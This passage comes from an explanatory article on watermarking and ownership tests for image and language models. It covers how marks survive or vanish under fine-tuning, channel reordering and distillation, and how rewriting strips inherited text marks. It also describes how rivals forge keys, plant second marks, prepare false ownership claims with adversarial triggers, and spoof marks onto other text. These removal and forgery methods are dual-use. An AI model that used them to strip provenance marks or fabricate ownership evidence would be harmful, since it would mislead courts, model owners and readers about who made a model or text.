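where n is the number of tokens, whereas adding the mark takes a change of about ε√n. For 50,000 tokens, the first is about 57 times the second, leaving constants aside. The thief would therefore have to move so far from the original that, by the proof's definition, the model would be of low quality.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The marked offsets are the thief's best guess at the original ones. Xue and colleagues note that most open language models, including the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, have no such offsets. A thief who finds them in a copy of one of these models can delete them and get the original back.
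- The thief changes only the offsets. Christ and colleagues argue informally that the result should extend to other changes, but leave the proof to future work. Fine-tuning normally changes all the weights.
- A model's quality depends on how close its offsets are to the original ones. In practice, a model can move away from the original and still write well.
- The text contains many different tokens, chosen where the model had several similarly likely options. With ε at 0.3, the guarantee only begins to say something useful at about 125 different tokens. Most texts in the paper's experiments had fewer than 100.

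In those experiments, Christ and colleagues attacked a marked copy of the open model OPT-6.7B by adding more random noise to the offsets. When the noise was as strong as the mark and ε was at least 0.6, the detector still found the mark in over 80% of texts. With twice as much noise and ε at 1, it found the mark in at least half, even though another language model rated the quality of the text at zero out of 100.

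The proof predicts that adding random noise will fail to remove the watermark, because the thief learns nothing about the original model from noise. Ordinary text does provide some information, since it shows how often people use each token. This may be why 500 steps of fine-tuning reduced detection from 98% to 24% in Gloaguen's tests. With adapters, which leave the offsets unchanged, detection was still 94% after 500 steps of fine-tuning and 62% after 2,500.

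### What removal costs the copier

A thief cannot remove the mark with 50% pruning, 2-bit rounding or random noise without ruining the model. Fine-tuning, however, erased marks while the standard quality scores stayed the same or improved.

Fine-tuning has drawbacks that those scores don't measure. The copier needs suitable data and computing power, and the model may get worse at other tasks. In Scharff's tests, fine-tuning a green-list model on German raised its score on a German knowledge test from 56.1% to 58.3%, but lowered its score on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 42.0% to 36.8%. A thief who only wanted to remove the mark might mind that loss, but a customer who wanted a better German model would probably accept it, and could weaken the mark without knowing it was there.

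Some removals take even less work. A thief can subtract the velocity mark's sine wave without retraining, or scramble a weight mark by reordering the network's channels. The model's outputs barely depend on weight marks, which is largely why these marks resist fine-tuning but are vulnerable to reordering.

If the uploader of suspect A's file only fine-tuned it, a weight mark is the company's best chance. Suspect B hides its weights, so the company must rely on marks that fine-tuning can weaken. It can compensate by collecting more outputs. Suppose a detector flags 22% of a fine-tuned language model's texts, when it should flag only 5% of unmarked texts. One flagged text is weak evidence, but in 100 texts the company would expect about 22 flags instead of 5. That surplus is nearly eight standard deviations, provided the 5% rate is accurate for the company's key and the texts are independent.

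## Copying by training a new model on the old one

A competitor who trains a student on a source model's answers never touches the source's weights, so the student can inherit a mark only through the output it imitates. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) state this rule for image classifiers in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, and it also applies to generators. A student trained on finished pictures can pick up a mark in the pictures, and one trained on velocities can pick up a mark in the velocities. Nothing in either kind of training pushes the student to copy the source's response to a secret input that the training never includes.

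### What the outputs can pass on

Information theory gives a stricter version of this rule. Let M be the owner's message, Y the outputs that the competitor collects, and S the finished student. The competitor doesn't know the message, so S depends on M only through Y. Training can lose information about the message but cannot create any, which gives

I(M; S) ≤ I(M; Y)

Here I is the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. If the outputs follow the same distribution whatever the message is, the right-hand side is zero. The student then carries no information about the message, so trying to read the message from it is no better than guessing. This is true for any training method and any number of outputs, as long as the student's starting weights are also unrelated to the message.

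However, small differences between the distributions can add up, so a mark much too faint to read in one picture may still be learnable from thousands. If the outputs are independent of one another for a given message, together they reveal at most the sum of what each reveals alone. For 2,000 pictures to carry a 32-bit message, the minimum each must reveal on average is therefore only 0.016 bits.

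A student model can inherit a distortion-free text watermark, because the watermark leaves the word probabilities unchanged only on average over keys. Ruling out inheritance would require them to be unchanged under every key. If the owner's key raises "grey" from 50% to 75% after certain tokens, as in the earlier tournament example, a student that sees this context often enough learns the 75%, and the owner can look for it.

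### Students of a marked image generator

Wang trained students on the four marked image generators compared in the previous section. Each student started from the same public, unmarked model as the sources and trained for 1,000 steps, either on the source's velocities or on 2,000 of its finished pictures. The table shows the share of bits the owner could read from each student. In the last row, the students learned from pictures made by an unmarked model.

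| The student learned from | Velocity mark | Weight mark | Trigger mark | Constant push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocities | 100% | 100% | 59.0% | 100% |
| Pictures | 75.8% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 99.9% |
| Unmarked pictures | 52.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 41.9% |

The two marks in the velocities transferred completely to students that learned from velocities, as the rule predicts. The trigger mark did not transfer, because its trigger was a secret point in the starting noise and the training examples almost never came near that point.

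The weight mark's transfer is surprising, since the students learned to imitate the source's velocities without using its weights. It transferred because the students and the source shared a starting point. When Wang started the students from random weights instead, the owner could read only 44.8% of the weight mark's bits, about the same as from students of an unmarked source. The velocity mark still transferred in full from all three random starting points.

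A likely explanation is that a marked source's weights differ slightly from the public model's, and this slightly changes its velocities. A student that starts from the public model and learns to match those velocities will tend to change its weights in a similar way. If it starts from random weights, it can reach nearly the same velocities with different weights and its hidden units in a different order. The information argument still holds, because the source's velocities do carry a little information about its weight mark, but the message can be read from the student's weights only if the student starts from the public model. Even then the mark is fragile, as reordering the student's channels reduced the share of bits read correctly to 53.6%.

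Karim and colleagues mention the same complication, citing Cloud and colleagues (2026), where a student model that shared its teacher's starting weights acquired traits that the outputs it imitated did not express. An owner who released an unmarked version of a model can therefore expect some copiers to start from it, but a careful copier would start from a different model.

The velocity mark survived in the students even though they were imperfect copies. For students that started from random weights, the squared error in velocity was about 2% of the source's squared velocity, roughly sixty times the mark's contribution. But most of that error lies outside the 32 secret directions or cancels out over many queries, so the owner can still read the message.

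### Learning from pictures alone

Suspect C, the competitor's new model, probably learned from finished pictures, since few services would give a competitor velocities. Only the constant push passed reliably to models trained on pictures, and the owner could read the whole message in 98.3% of attempts. With the sine-shaped push, the owner never read the whole message but read 75.8% of the bits correctly, or about 24 of 32. Random guessing would match that many about once in 300 attempts.

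Most of this remaining trace came from a faint colour offset that was the same in every picture. In a separate test with three keys, Wang estimated the offset from 256 pairs of marked and clean pictures and subtracted it from the students' training pictures. This lowered the share of bits read correctly from 73.7% to 50.4%; the share for students of an unmarked source was 47.5%.

A constant offset shows up even though the reading is designed to cancel anything constant, probably because a student has to make up the whole offset in whatever time remains. It therefore corrects a half-formed picture more strongly late in the process than early, and that difference does not cancel against the sine.

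Subtracting the offset requires clean pictures made from the same starting noise. The provider has these pictures, but the competitor normally does not. The provider therefore has to choose between subtracting the offset, which makes its pictures slightly more accurate, and leaving it in, which puts a weak trace in any student trained on them.

The constant push involves the same choice on a larger scale. It disturbs the finished pictures far more than the sine does, which is why a student can learn it from them, but it also lowers their quality. The marked source's distance from real pictures was 5.2% greater than the unmarked model's with the constant push, and no greater with the sine. An owner who doesn't want the mark to affect the pictures must give up most of the chance that a student will inherit it from them.

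Sources marked through low-rank adapters pass on more of their marks, again because adapters disturb the pictures more. When students learned from these sources' uncorrected pictures, every five-bit message passed in full. For 32-bit messages, the whole message came through only 4% of the time, but the owner read 92.1% of the bits, or between 29 and 30. Random guessing gets at least 29 right less than once in 700,000 attempts. Wang also marked the two large generators through adapters, so they may pass on more of their marks too, but Wang did not train students on them.

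### Marking each output a student might copy

If a mark passes to a new model only through the output that model is trained to imitate, an owner who serves two kinds of output needs a mark in both. Karim and colleagues built TwinMark for this case. An image classifier can return scores, one for each label, or features, the numbers from which it computes the scores. TwinMark writes one secret 64-bit message into both.

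To mark the features, the owner chooses a fixed set of ordinary pictures. For every pair of features, the program multiplies the two values and averages the product over those pictures. It then combines these averages using the key, and the sign of each combination gives one bit. Training pushes the signs towards the message. To mark the scores, the program adds a faint secret pattern to them, different for each label, and later reads the pattern from the average scores for each label. Averages help because a student's errors on different pictures partly cancel.

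Karim and colleagues first tested each mark on its own, with ten source models that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. The table gives the share of bits read correctly from the students.

| Mark in the source | Students that copied features | Students that copied scores |
|---|---|---|
| In the features | 97.3% | 51.9% |
| In the scores | 50.3% | 88.6% |

When one source carried both marks, every student tested positive for the mark in the output it had copied, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. Marking lowered the source's accuracy from 62.6% to 61.4%. These students started from the same weights as their sources, but the tests also detected the marks in 39 of 40 students with other designs and other starting weights.

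Whether a student model inherits a mark depends on how the mark was trained in as well as where it was placed. When Karim and colleagues added the score mark to a finished classifier instead of training the classifier with it, only two of ten students inherited a detectable mark. The feature mark also depends on the coordinates in which a service returns its features. Rotating the whole list of features keeps all the information in it but makes the mark unreadable to an owner who has only the key.

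### Radioactive text

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a radioactive watermark for language models, meaning one that leaves a detectable trace in a student model trained on watermarked text (as recounted in *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026). The term was already in use in computer vision in 2020, when researchers marked training pictures and detected the mark in models trained on them, even when only 1% of the pictures carried it.

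With a green list, if the key puts "grey" on the list after "was", the teacher writes "was grey" a little too often, and so does a student that learns from its text. The signal is weaker in the student's text. In an example from *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2025), the teacher's text had a z-score of about 20 and the student's about 6, still above the paper's threshold of 4.

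An inherited text watermark can also cause trouble for its owner, because the student model may put it on text that the owner's model did not generate.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, present a text watermark that they recommend for detecting distillation as well as for identifying text. It builds on a distortion-free method called Gumbel-max. The key and the last few tokens give every candidate word a number R between 0 and 1, and the program picks the word with the highest value of

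R^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for the word. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, with R values of 0.6 and 0.8. The results are 0.36 and 0.64, so the program writes "overcast". With one key and one context, the same word wins every time. A service that used this method would give everyone the same answer to the same question, and the model could get stuck repeating itself.

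TextSeal restores some variety by choosing at random between two keys for each token. Suppose it uses the first key 90% of the time. If the two keys favour different words in the example, the first key's choice appears in 90% of the answers, and if they favour the same word, that word appears in all of them. An unmarked model would use each word half the time, so the answers still contain a strong pattern for a student model to learn.

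To test a text, the detector calculates −ln(1 − R) for each token under both keys and takes a weighted average. Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average. A token with R values of 0.9 under the first key and 0.4 under the second would score

0.9 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 2.12

The detector gives more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible, and it can search a long document for marked passages. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people saw no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text. Marking adds at most 0.3% to the time spent choosing tokens.

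### Finding the trace through queries

When a suspect model's weights are unavailable, the original test counts the tokens in its text that the watermark key favours. It counts only tokens whose preceding tokens also appear in a sample of the teacher's watermarked text, because the student could not have learned the pattern in other contexts. The more preceding tokens the watermark uses, the less often the same context recurs.

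Chang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TextSeal, developed a test that does not depend on exact repetition. It works in four steps:

1. The owner collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions in one subject. The owner also has the teacher answer 512 other questions, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys.
2. A small unmarked model, the probe, reads all these texts. For each text, the program calculates how the probe's weights would have to change to make that text more likely. It then averages the changes for the suspect and for each key.
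3. Most of each average reflects the subject and ordinary style. The program removes the 100 directions in which the texts of unmarked models vary most.
4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining change points in the same direction as the suspect's.

If the model is unrelated, the real key is equally likely to appear at any place in the ranking, so the probability that it comes first by chance is one in a thousand. This probability, too, is an average over the keys an owner might have drawn.

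Chang and colleagues used TextSeal to watermark a 14-billion-weight teacher model, then trained student models of 24 designs on 1,900 of the teacher's worked solutions to mathematics problems. They tested 1,200 students for each context length. The table shows the share of students detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Preceding tokens used by the mark | New test | Counting favoured words |
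|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

The new test mostly missed students that had failed to learn the mathematics, which would be little use to a competitor. It also worked on students of a teacher marked with SynthID-Text. With a context of three tokens, it detected 78% of them, while counting words detected 4% at the same false-positive rate.

These students trained only on marked solutions. When Chang and colleagues mixed in unmarked solutions from the same teacher, detection was no better than chance if 10% or less of the solutions were marked, and the detection rate passed 90% once three quarters were. These figures are for a context of three tokens and a false-positive rate of 1%. A competitor who collects text from several providers might therefore escape detection by all of them without trying to.

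The owner also has to test the suspect model on the subject it learned from the teacher. Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher showed little or no trace of the watermark when the owner tested them on programming or general conversation, so a negative result in one subject does not rule out copying in another.

The effect of further training on detection depends on the type of training. After reinforcement learning, in which the student practises tasks and learns from its results, the test still detected at least 93% of students at a false-positive rate of 1%. After ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked solutions to programming and science problems, it detected 1% or 2%, which is close to chance.

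Chang and colleagues argue that the mark remains in the weights even then, though someone who sees only the text can't detect it. Their evidence is a test that uses the student's weights and the exact solutions the student trained on. They acknowledge in their appendix that this shows the student still remembers those solutions, not that the watermark survives. On new questions, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

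### A mark passed on through scores

A student model can also learn from another model's scores without seeing any of its text. The student writes answers, the other model scores them, and training favours the kinds of answers that score well. A watermark in the other model's text cannot reach the student this way, so *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the scores.

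The owner of the scoring model registers a set of arbitrary preferences, such as double over single quotation marks, or "So" over "Therefore" before a conclusion. Some concern the method, such as whether a program works from the top down or from the bottom up. If an answer is good enough, the scoring model adds five points out of 100 for the preferred option and subtracts five for the other, so two answers that would otherwise both score 80 receive 85 and 75. The student model receives only the final scores, but over many rounds it learns to favour the options that score higher.

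With one preference at a time, the share of correct answers that followed the preference was 6 to 65 percentage points higher than in students that had received ordinary scores. With four preferences at once, the average increase was 8 to 15 points across nine pairs of student and scoring model. In the single-preference tests, task performance changed by −0.3 to +2.1 points. The students also showed the preferences on problem sets they had not trained on.

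Li and colleagues tested whether a suspect model had learned from marked scores by comparing it with 100 reference models that had not. All eight marked students followed the registered preferences more closely than any reference model did. None of 40 unmarked models from other families crossed the threshold.

Four preferences with two options each allow only 16 combinations, so this mark cannot carry a long message. A model without the mark might also happen to share all four preferences. A claim of copying therefore depends on how well the reference models represent the models a competitor could have built independently. With 100 reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 101.

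Ordinary further training weakened the formatting preferences but left the preferred solution methods mostly intact. Training aimed at removing the mark weakened it much more, reducing one effect to 1.8 percentage points.

### Rewriting the text before training

A competitor can have another model reword the collected answers before training on them. The new model then learns the facts and reasoning, but not the word choices that carried the mark. Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) write in *Asking Back* that such work shows rewriting can strip the marks without losing the knowledge.

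Chang and colleagues found the same in their own tests. Most students were still detectable after light rewording, but heavier rewriting largely defeated both the new test and word counting, without making the students worse at mathematics. Rewriting takes computation, but a competitor who expects a watermark may consider it worthwhile.

One response is to mark something other than the choice of words. Yang and colleagues gave a teacher hidden instructions to end its answers with a follow-up question, such as what the user plans to do with the result. In a first test, a student trained on these answers ended 99.6% of its own with a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a student trained on the same teacher's answers when the teacher had no such instruction.

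They then trained 63 students from three model families on another teacher's answers, including unmarked controls. Students from the Gemma family asked follow-up questions 89% as often as the teacher, those from OLMo 81% and those from Qwen 45%. Students also picked up the habit when only about a fifth of the training examples contained it. In a small study, 20 people rated the marked answers nearly the same as ordinary ones.

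This answers the objection only in part. Yang and colleagues reworded the users' questions before the teacher answered them, but left rewriting the answers to future work. Someone who rewrites the answers could delete the question at the end. Yang and colleagues also tested a less obvious version that adds advice such as "In practice, this works best when" within the answer, which might be harder to remove.

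Follow-up questions are weaker evidence of copying than a keyed mark, because many assistants ask them anyway. A high rate of these questions might justify a closer look at a suspect model. But there is no secret key from which to calculate an error rate, so the owner would need to compare the suspect with a range of models that had not learned from the teacher.

### Use against real competitors

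Anthropic and Google have both reported large-scale attempts to harvest their models' answers, according to Chang and colleagues. The harvesters spread their requests over many accounts and resellers, which makes the harvesting hard to spot while it is happening. A radioactive watermark could provide evidence afterwards. However, neither Chang and colleagues nor the other studies of inherited marks described here report a developer publicly using a watermark as evidence of distillation, although such a case may exist.

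Such evidence may also take time to appear. Student models may be able to inherit Claude's SynthID-based text mark, but only from answers Claude gave after marking began in August 2026.

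## What a detected mark proves about ownership

Suppose the company finds its 32-bit message in suspect A's file. To conclude that the uploader took its model, the company has to establish four things:

1. An unrelated model would almost never produce the same message by chance.
2. The company fixed its key and message before it saw the suspect model.
3. Nobody else could have planted the mark, or prepared a key that matches models its holder never marked.
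4. The uploader had no permission to use the model.

A chance match is easiest to rule out for marks in weights or velocities, because their false-positive rate can be calculated from the length of the message. For the other marks, the company has to measure the false-positive rate on unmarked models or content. Even a very low rate means little if the claimant chose the key after looking at the suspect model or content.

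### Keys made to fit

In an ambiguity attack, a rival examines a model, which may be unmarked or already carry its real owner's mark, and then constructs a key that extracts a message from it. With Uchida's weight mark, the rival can solve for a key that gives any message. With triggers, the rival can show the model some strange pictures and use them and its answers as the key. With a green list, someone who tries 100,000 keys on an unmarked text should find about three that raise its z-score above 4.

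The velocity mark is vulnerable too. Anyone who can query the velocities can estimate the direction of the push, because the carrier is public. Wang proves that many different keys fit the same direction. For example, suppose a push north on a flat map encodes a two-bit message. If the key is the directions north-east and north-west, the message is 11, because adding them gives north. If the key is north-east and south-east, the message is 10, because subtracting south-east from north-east also gives north.

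With more dimensions, there are far more keys to choose from. If a picture has D values and the key has k directions, the space containing those directions can turn in

(k − 1)(D − k)

independent ways without losing the push. For 3,072 values and 32 directions, that is 31 × 3,040 = 94,240.

This freedom keeps the owner's key secret, but a rival doesn't need that key. The rival can pick any space that contains the push and choose 32 directions in it that give any message they like. Wang's false-positive rate of 2^−32 doesn't protect against this, because it holds only if the key is independent of the model.

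A judge could require claimants to generate their directions from a random seed, as Wang's program does. But each seed has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing a chosen 32-bit message, and ordinary computers can try that many seeds, so a false claimant could search for one that works. The company therefore needs to register its key before it releases the model, when outsiders can't yet measure the push.

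### Registering a key

The cryptographic commitments used by Adi and colleagues stop a claimant from changing a key, but they don't show when the claimant committed to it. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a trusted timestamp. The owner computes one commitment from the owner's name, the model, the triggers and the planned answers, and posts it on a public board that records the date. If two people later claim the same model with valid marks, the earlier date wins, so a thief who needs the finished model to forge a key will lose.

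The same procedure would work for the other kinds of mark. The company would commit to its key, its message and the number of bits that must match. It should also have to disclose how many keys it registered. If it registered a million 32-bit keys and tried them all on a thousand unrelated models, it would have about a one in five chance of at least one match.

Registration depends on an honest timestamping service or a blockchain, and on owners using it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker who registers a mark before the true owner would win the dispute. An employee who leaks a model before its release could do this.

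### A second mark in the same model

A thief who has the weights can also train a second mark into the model and present it as the original. Li and colleagues tried this on four image classifiers carrying Adi and colleagues' trigger mark. The attacker had 5,000 of the original training pictures and trained for at most ten passes through the data. The table shows the share of ordinary pictures each model classified correctly and the share of triggers that still gave the planned answer after the attack.

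| Pictures | Ordinary accuracy, before → after | Owner's mark | Thief's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% → 97.4% | 48.8% | 93.0% |
| Faces | 98.4% → 95.4% | 53.3% | 98.0% |
| Traffic signs | 96.0% → 95.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Small colour photographs | 84.7% → 84.0% | 98.2% | 98.0% |

Adi and colleagues argued that fine-tuning would reveal which mark came later, because the thief's mark would fade faster. Li and colleagues repeated the test and found that the owner's mark faded faster on all four tasks. On three of them, the thief's mark still worked for an average of 82% of its triggers after fine-tuning, compared with 57% for the owner's.

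An early copy of the model is better evidence. The owner can produce a version that contains only the owner's mark, but even the thief's earliest version contains the owner's mark. This argument fails if the thief removes the owner's mark before adding a new one. With the velocity mark, for example, a thief can subtract the sine wave and then train in a new push. The owner then needs a dated commitment to the model itself and some other way to show that the thief's model descends from it.

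NeuralMark is designed to keep a weight mark readable after overwriting, whereas Li and colleagues try to make a second mark useless to the thief. The owner creates a digital signature that nobody else can forge, and the signature determines secret bits that constrain the network from the start of training. The network's ordinary accuracy therefore comes to depend on those bits. When the researchers later trained in different bits, the network lost its accuracy, and restoring it took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch.

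The owner must add this mark when first training the model, so it can't be used on models that already exist. Li and colleagues tested it on six classification tasks, including speech and human activity, but not on generators. A signature shows only whose mark it is, and a thief can sign a mark too, so the protection depends on how much the thief's mark would damage the model.

### False claims prepared in advance

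Registration does not stop an accuser from preparing a key that will match other people's future models. Adi and colleagues required their scheme to prevent this, but Liu and colleagues found a way to do it with adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. These pictures often fool other classifiers built for the same task, even ones trained on different data.

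The accuser trains a model and several practice models, alters 100 pictures until these models mislabel them as intended, and registers the pictures as triggers. A model that a competitor later trains independently tends to make the same mistakes, and the judge finds a valid commitment with an earlier date.

Liu and colleagues tried this against six ownership tests, four based on watermarks and two on fingerprints. The table shows the results for the trigger test of Adi and colleagues, scored as the share of triggers for which the model gave the planned answer. The falsely accused models differed from the accuser's in design and training data. As far as the researchers could tell, this was also true of Amazon's model.

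| Task | Highest score of an unrelated model with honest triggers | Lowest score of a real copy | Score of the falsely accused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 10% | 48% | 94.3% |
| Ten kinds of larger photograph | 15% | 32% | 72.6% |
| Faces (Amazon's Rekognition service) | 25.7% | 59% | 68.4% |

The false claims succeeded against all six tests when the researchers set the threshold halfway between the scores of unrelated models and real copies, and against five when they raised it to the lowest score of a real copy. Preparing the triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the practice models. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, unrelated models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so.

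The attack defeats Adi's scheme because the accuser uses pictures that many models mislabel in the same way. The scheme's theory assumes that a model's labels for meaningless pictures are random, in which case an innocent model would almost never match a long list of labels.

A neutral judge has two good ways to catch this fraud:

- The judge can train several unrelated models and show them the triggers. If they also give the planned answers, the triggers prove nothing. The judge must limit how many claims each accuser can bring, or an accuser could use repeated claims to learn how to get past these models. The check also requires registration before the suspect model existed. Otherwise the accuser can tailor the triggers to that model alone.
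- The judge can choose the triggers. For a mark like Adi's, the owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing each model, even though most models never end up in a dispute.

A competitor can also train its model to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this reduced a falsely accused model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, still slightly above the halfway threshold of 29%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

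A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove a match without revealing the triggers. That secrecy can make this fraud harder to detect, because the judge cannot try the triggers on unrelated models. The proof would also have to show that those models do not give the planned answers.

Liu and colleagues tested only classifiers and assumed that the accuser had data similar to the competitor's. A generator's planned answer can be much harder to match than one of ten labels. For example, finding a prompt that makes unrelated image generators produce the same 48-bit pattern would be difficult. But an accuser could register questions that most language models answer in the same odd way, so testing unrelated models is still worthwhile.

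The study leaves out weight marks on the grounds that thieves can remove them too easily. Independently trained networks usually have different weights, so a false accuser would struggle to prepare a weight key in advance. Their velocity fields may be much more alike, because the networks learn to turn noise into similar pictures. A false accuser might therefore find a sine-shaped tendency in one model and register a key that extracts the same message from other models. A judge can make this harder by querying blends of noise and real pictures, for which a well-trained model's average velocity should not change with time.

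### Marked text from another model

A provider that finds its watermark in a text can't be sure that its model wrote the text. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on a watermarked model's answers, then used the pattern it inherited to put the same mark on other text. This attack, called spoofing, can make a detector attribute false news to a trusted provider. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the provider's internal scores. An and colleagues report that the method worked on both green-list and sampling-based marks. They could also strengthen the forged mark without noticeably reducing quality, so a strong signal does not rule out forgery.

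This creates a conflict between using an output watermark as evidence of copying and using it to identify the company's own output. If the mark passes to suspect C, the competitor's student model, the company has evidence of copying. But marked content in circulation, like suspect D's pictures, might then have come from the competitor's model. If the company proves in court that the competitor's model produces the mark, it also gives others reason to doubt that marked content came from its own model.

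A longer context should make a text mark harder for a student model to inherit, which would make forgery harder but also weaken the evidence of copying. Signed metadata avoids this conflict because a student cannot learn to produce valid signatures, but anyone can remove the metadata. A provider could also keep a record of its answers and check whether a disputed text is among them, though this would somewhat reduce its users' privacy.

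### An ownership test that embeds nothing

Some ownership tests use traits that a model acquires in ordinary training. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, rely on the fact that diffusion models reconstruct their training pictures more accurately than pictures they have not seen. The owner keeps some of the training pictures private and uses them as evidence. The test, called MiO, has four steps:

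1. The examiner adds noise to each private picture at 50 random levels, and the suspect model estimates the clean picture each time.
2. The examiner calculates the 50 errors and takes their 25th percentile, which a quarter of them fall below.
3. A separate network sets a limit for each picture, low enough that only one in 1,000 unseen pictures should fall below it.
4. The examiner counts how many private pictures fall below their limits.

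Of 5,000 private pictures, about five should fall below the limit on an unrelated model. The probability of twenty doing so is less than one in a million. In tests on small colour photographs, about three quarters of the owner's training pictures fell below the limit, and this share barely changed after 500 steps of fine-tuning.

MiO does not affect the quality of the model's pictures, and an owner can use it for a model released without a watermark. Reordering the channels should not affect the result, because the test depends only on the model's responses. However, MiO carries no message, so it cannot identify the customer who leaked a copy. It also does not help with suspect C. When Jiang and colleagues trained a new model on 50,000 pictures from the source, none of the private pictures fell below the limit.

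Jiang and colleagues assume that the examiner has the weights of both models, which fits suspect A. The test uses only the model's responses to noisy pictures, so it might also work through a service that offered access like Wang's velocity queries, but it would not work through suspect B's ordinary picture service.

The error rate is less certain than a random key's. If the limits were slightly too generous, so that five unseen pictures in 1,000 fell below them instead of one, an unrelated model would have about 25 of the private pictures below the limit and would probably fail the test. A better model might also reconstruct all pictures more accurately, including ones it had never seen. MiO has a second check against public reference models, but it compares them with the owner's model, not the suspect.

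Two companies may also have trained on the same pictures. Liu and colleagues found a related problem in dataset inference, an earlier test that looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. On small colour photographs, an unrelated model scored 90 out of 100, while a real copy scored only 72.8. An owner who uses MiO therefore needs to show that the evidence pictures were private, and should register them before the dispute so that nobody can claim the owner chose them to fit.

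### Permission and the courts

Even a genuine match does not show that anyone broke a rule. A licence may allow the suspect to fine-tune the model, sell access to it or pass it on. If each customer's copy carries a different message, the message identifies which copy leaked, but that customer may have been hacked, and someone else may now be running the model.

Permission is harder to judge for a student model. A trace of the company's output mark suggests that the competitor trained on marked text or pictures, but the competitor may have collected them from public websites without using the company's service. The company would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that the competitor broke its terms of use.

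The public cases offer little guidance on how courts would treat a watermark. The Miqu and Llama3-V disputes ended in admissions, so no judge had to assess a hidden mark. The research described here cites no court ruling that a watermark proved one model was copied from another, although one may exist. A licence could reduce the uncertainty by naming the test, the threshold and an independent key holder before the customer receives the model.
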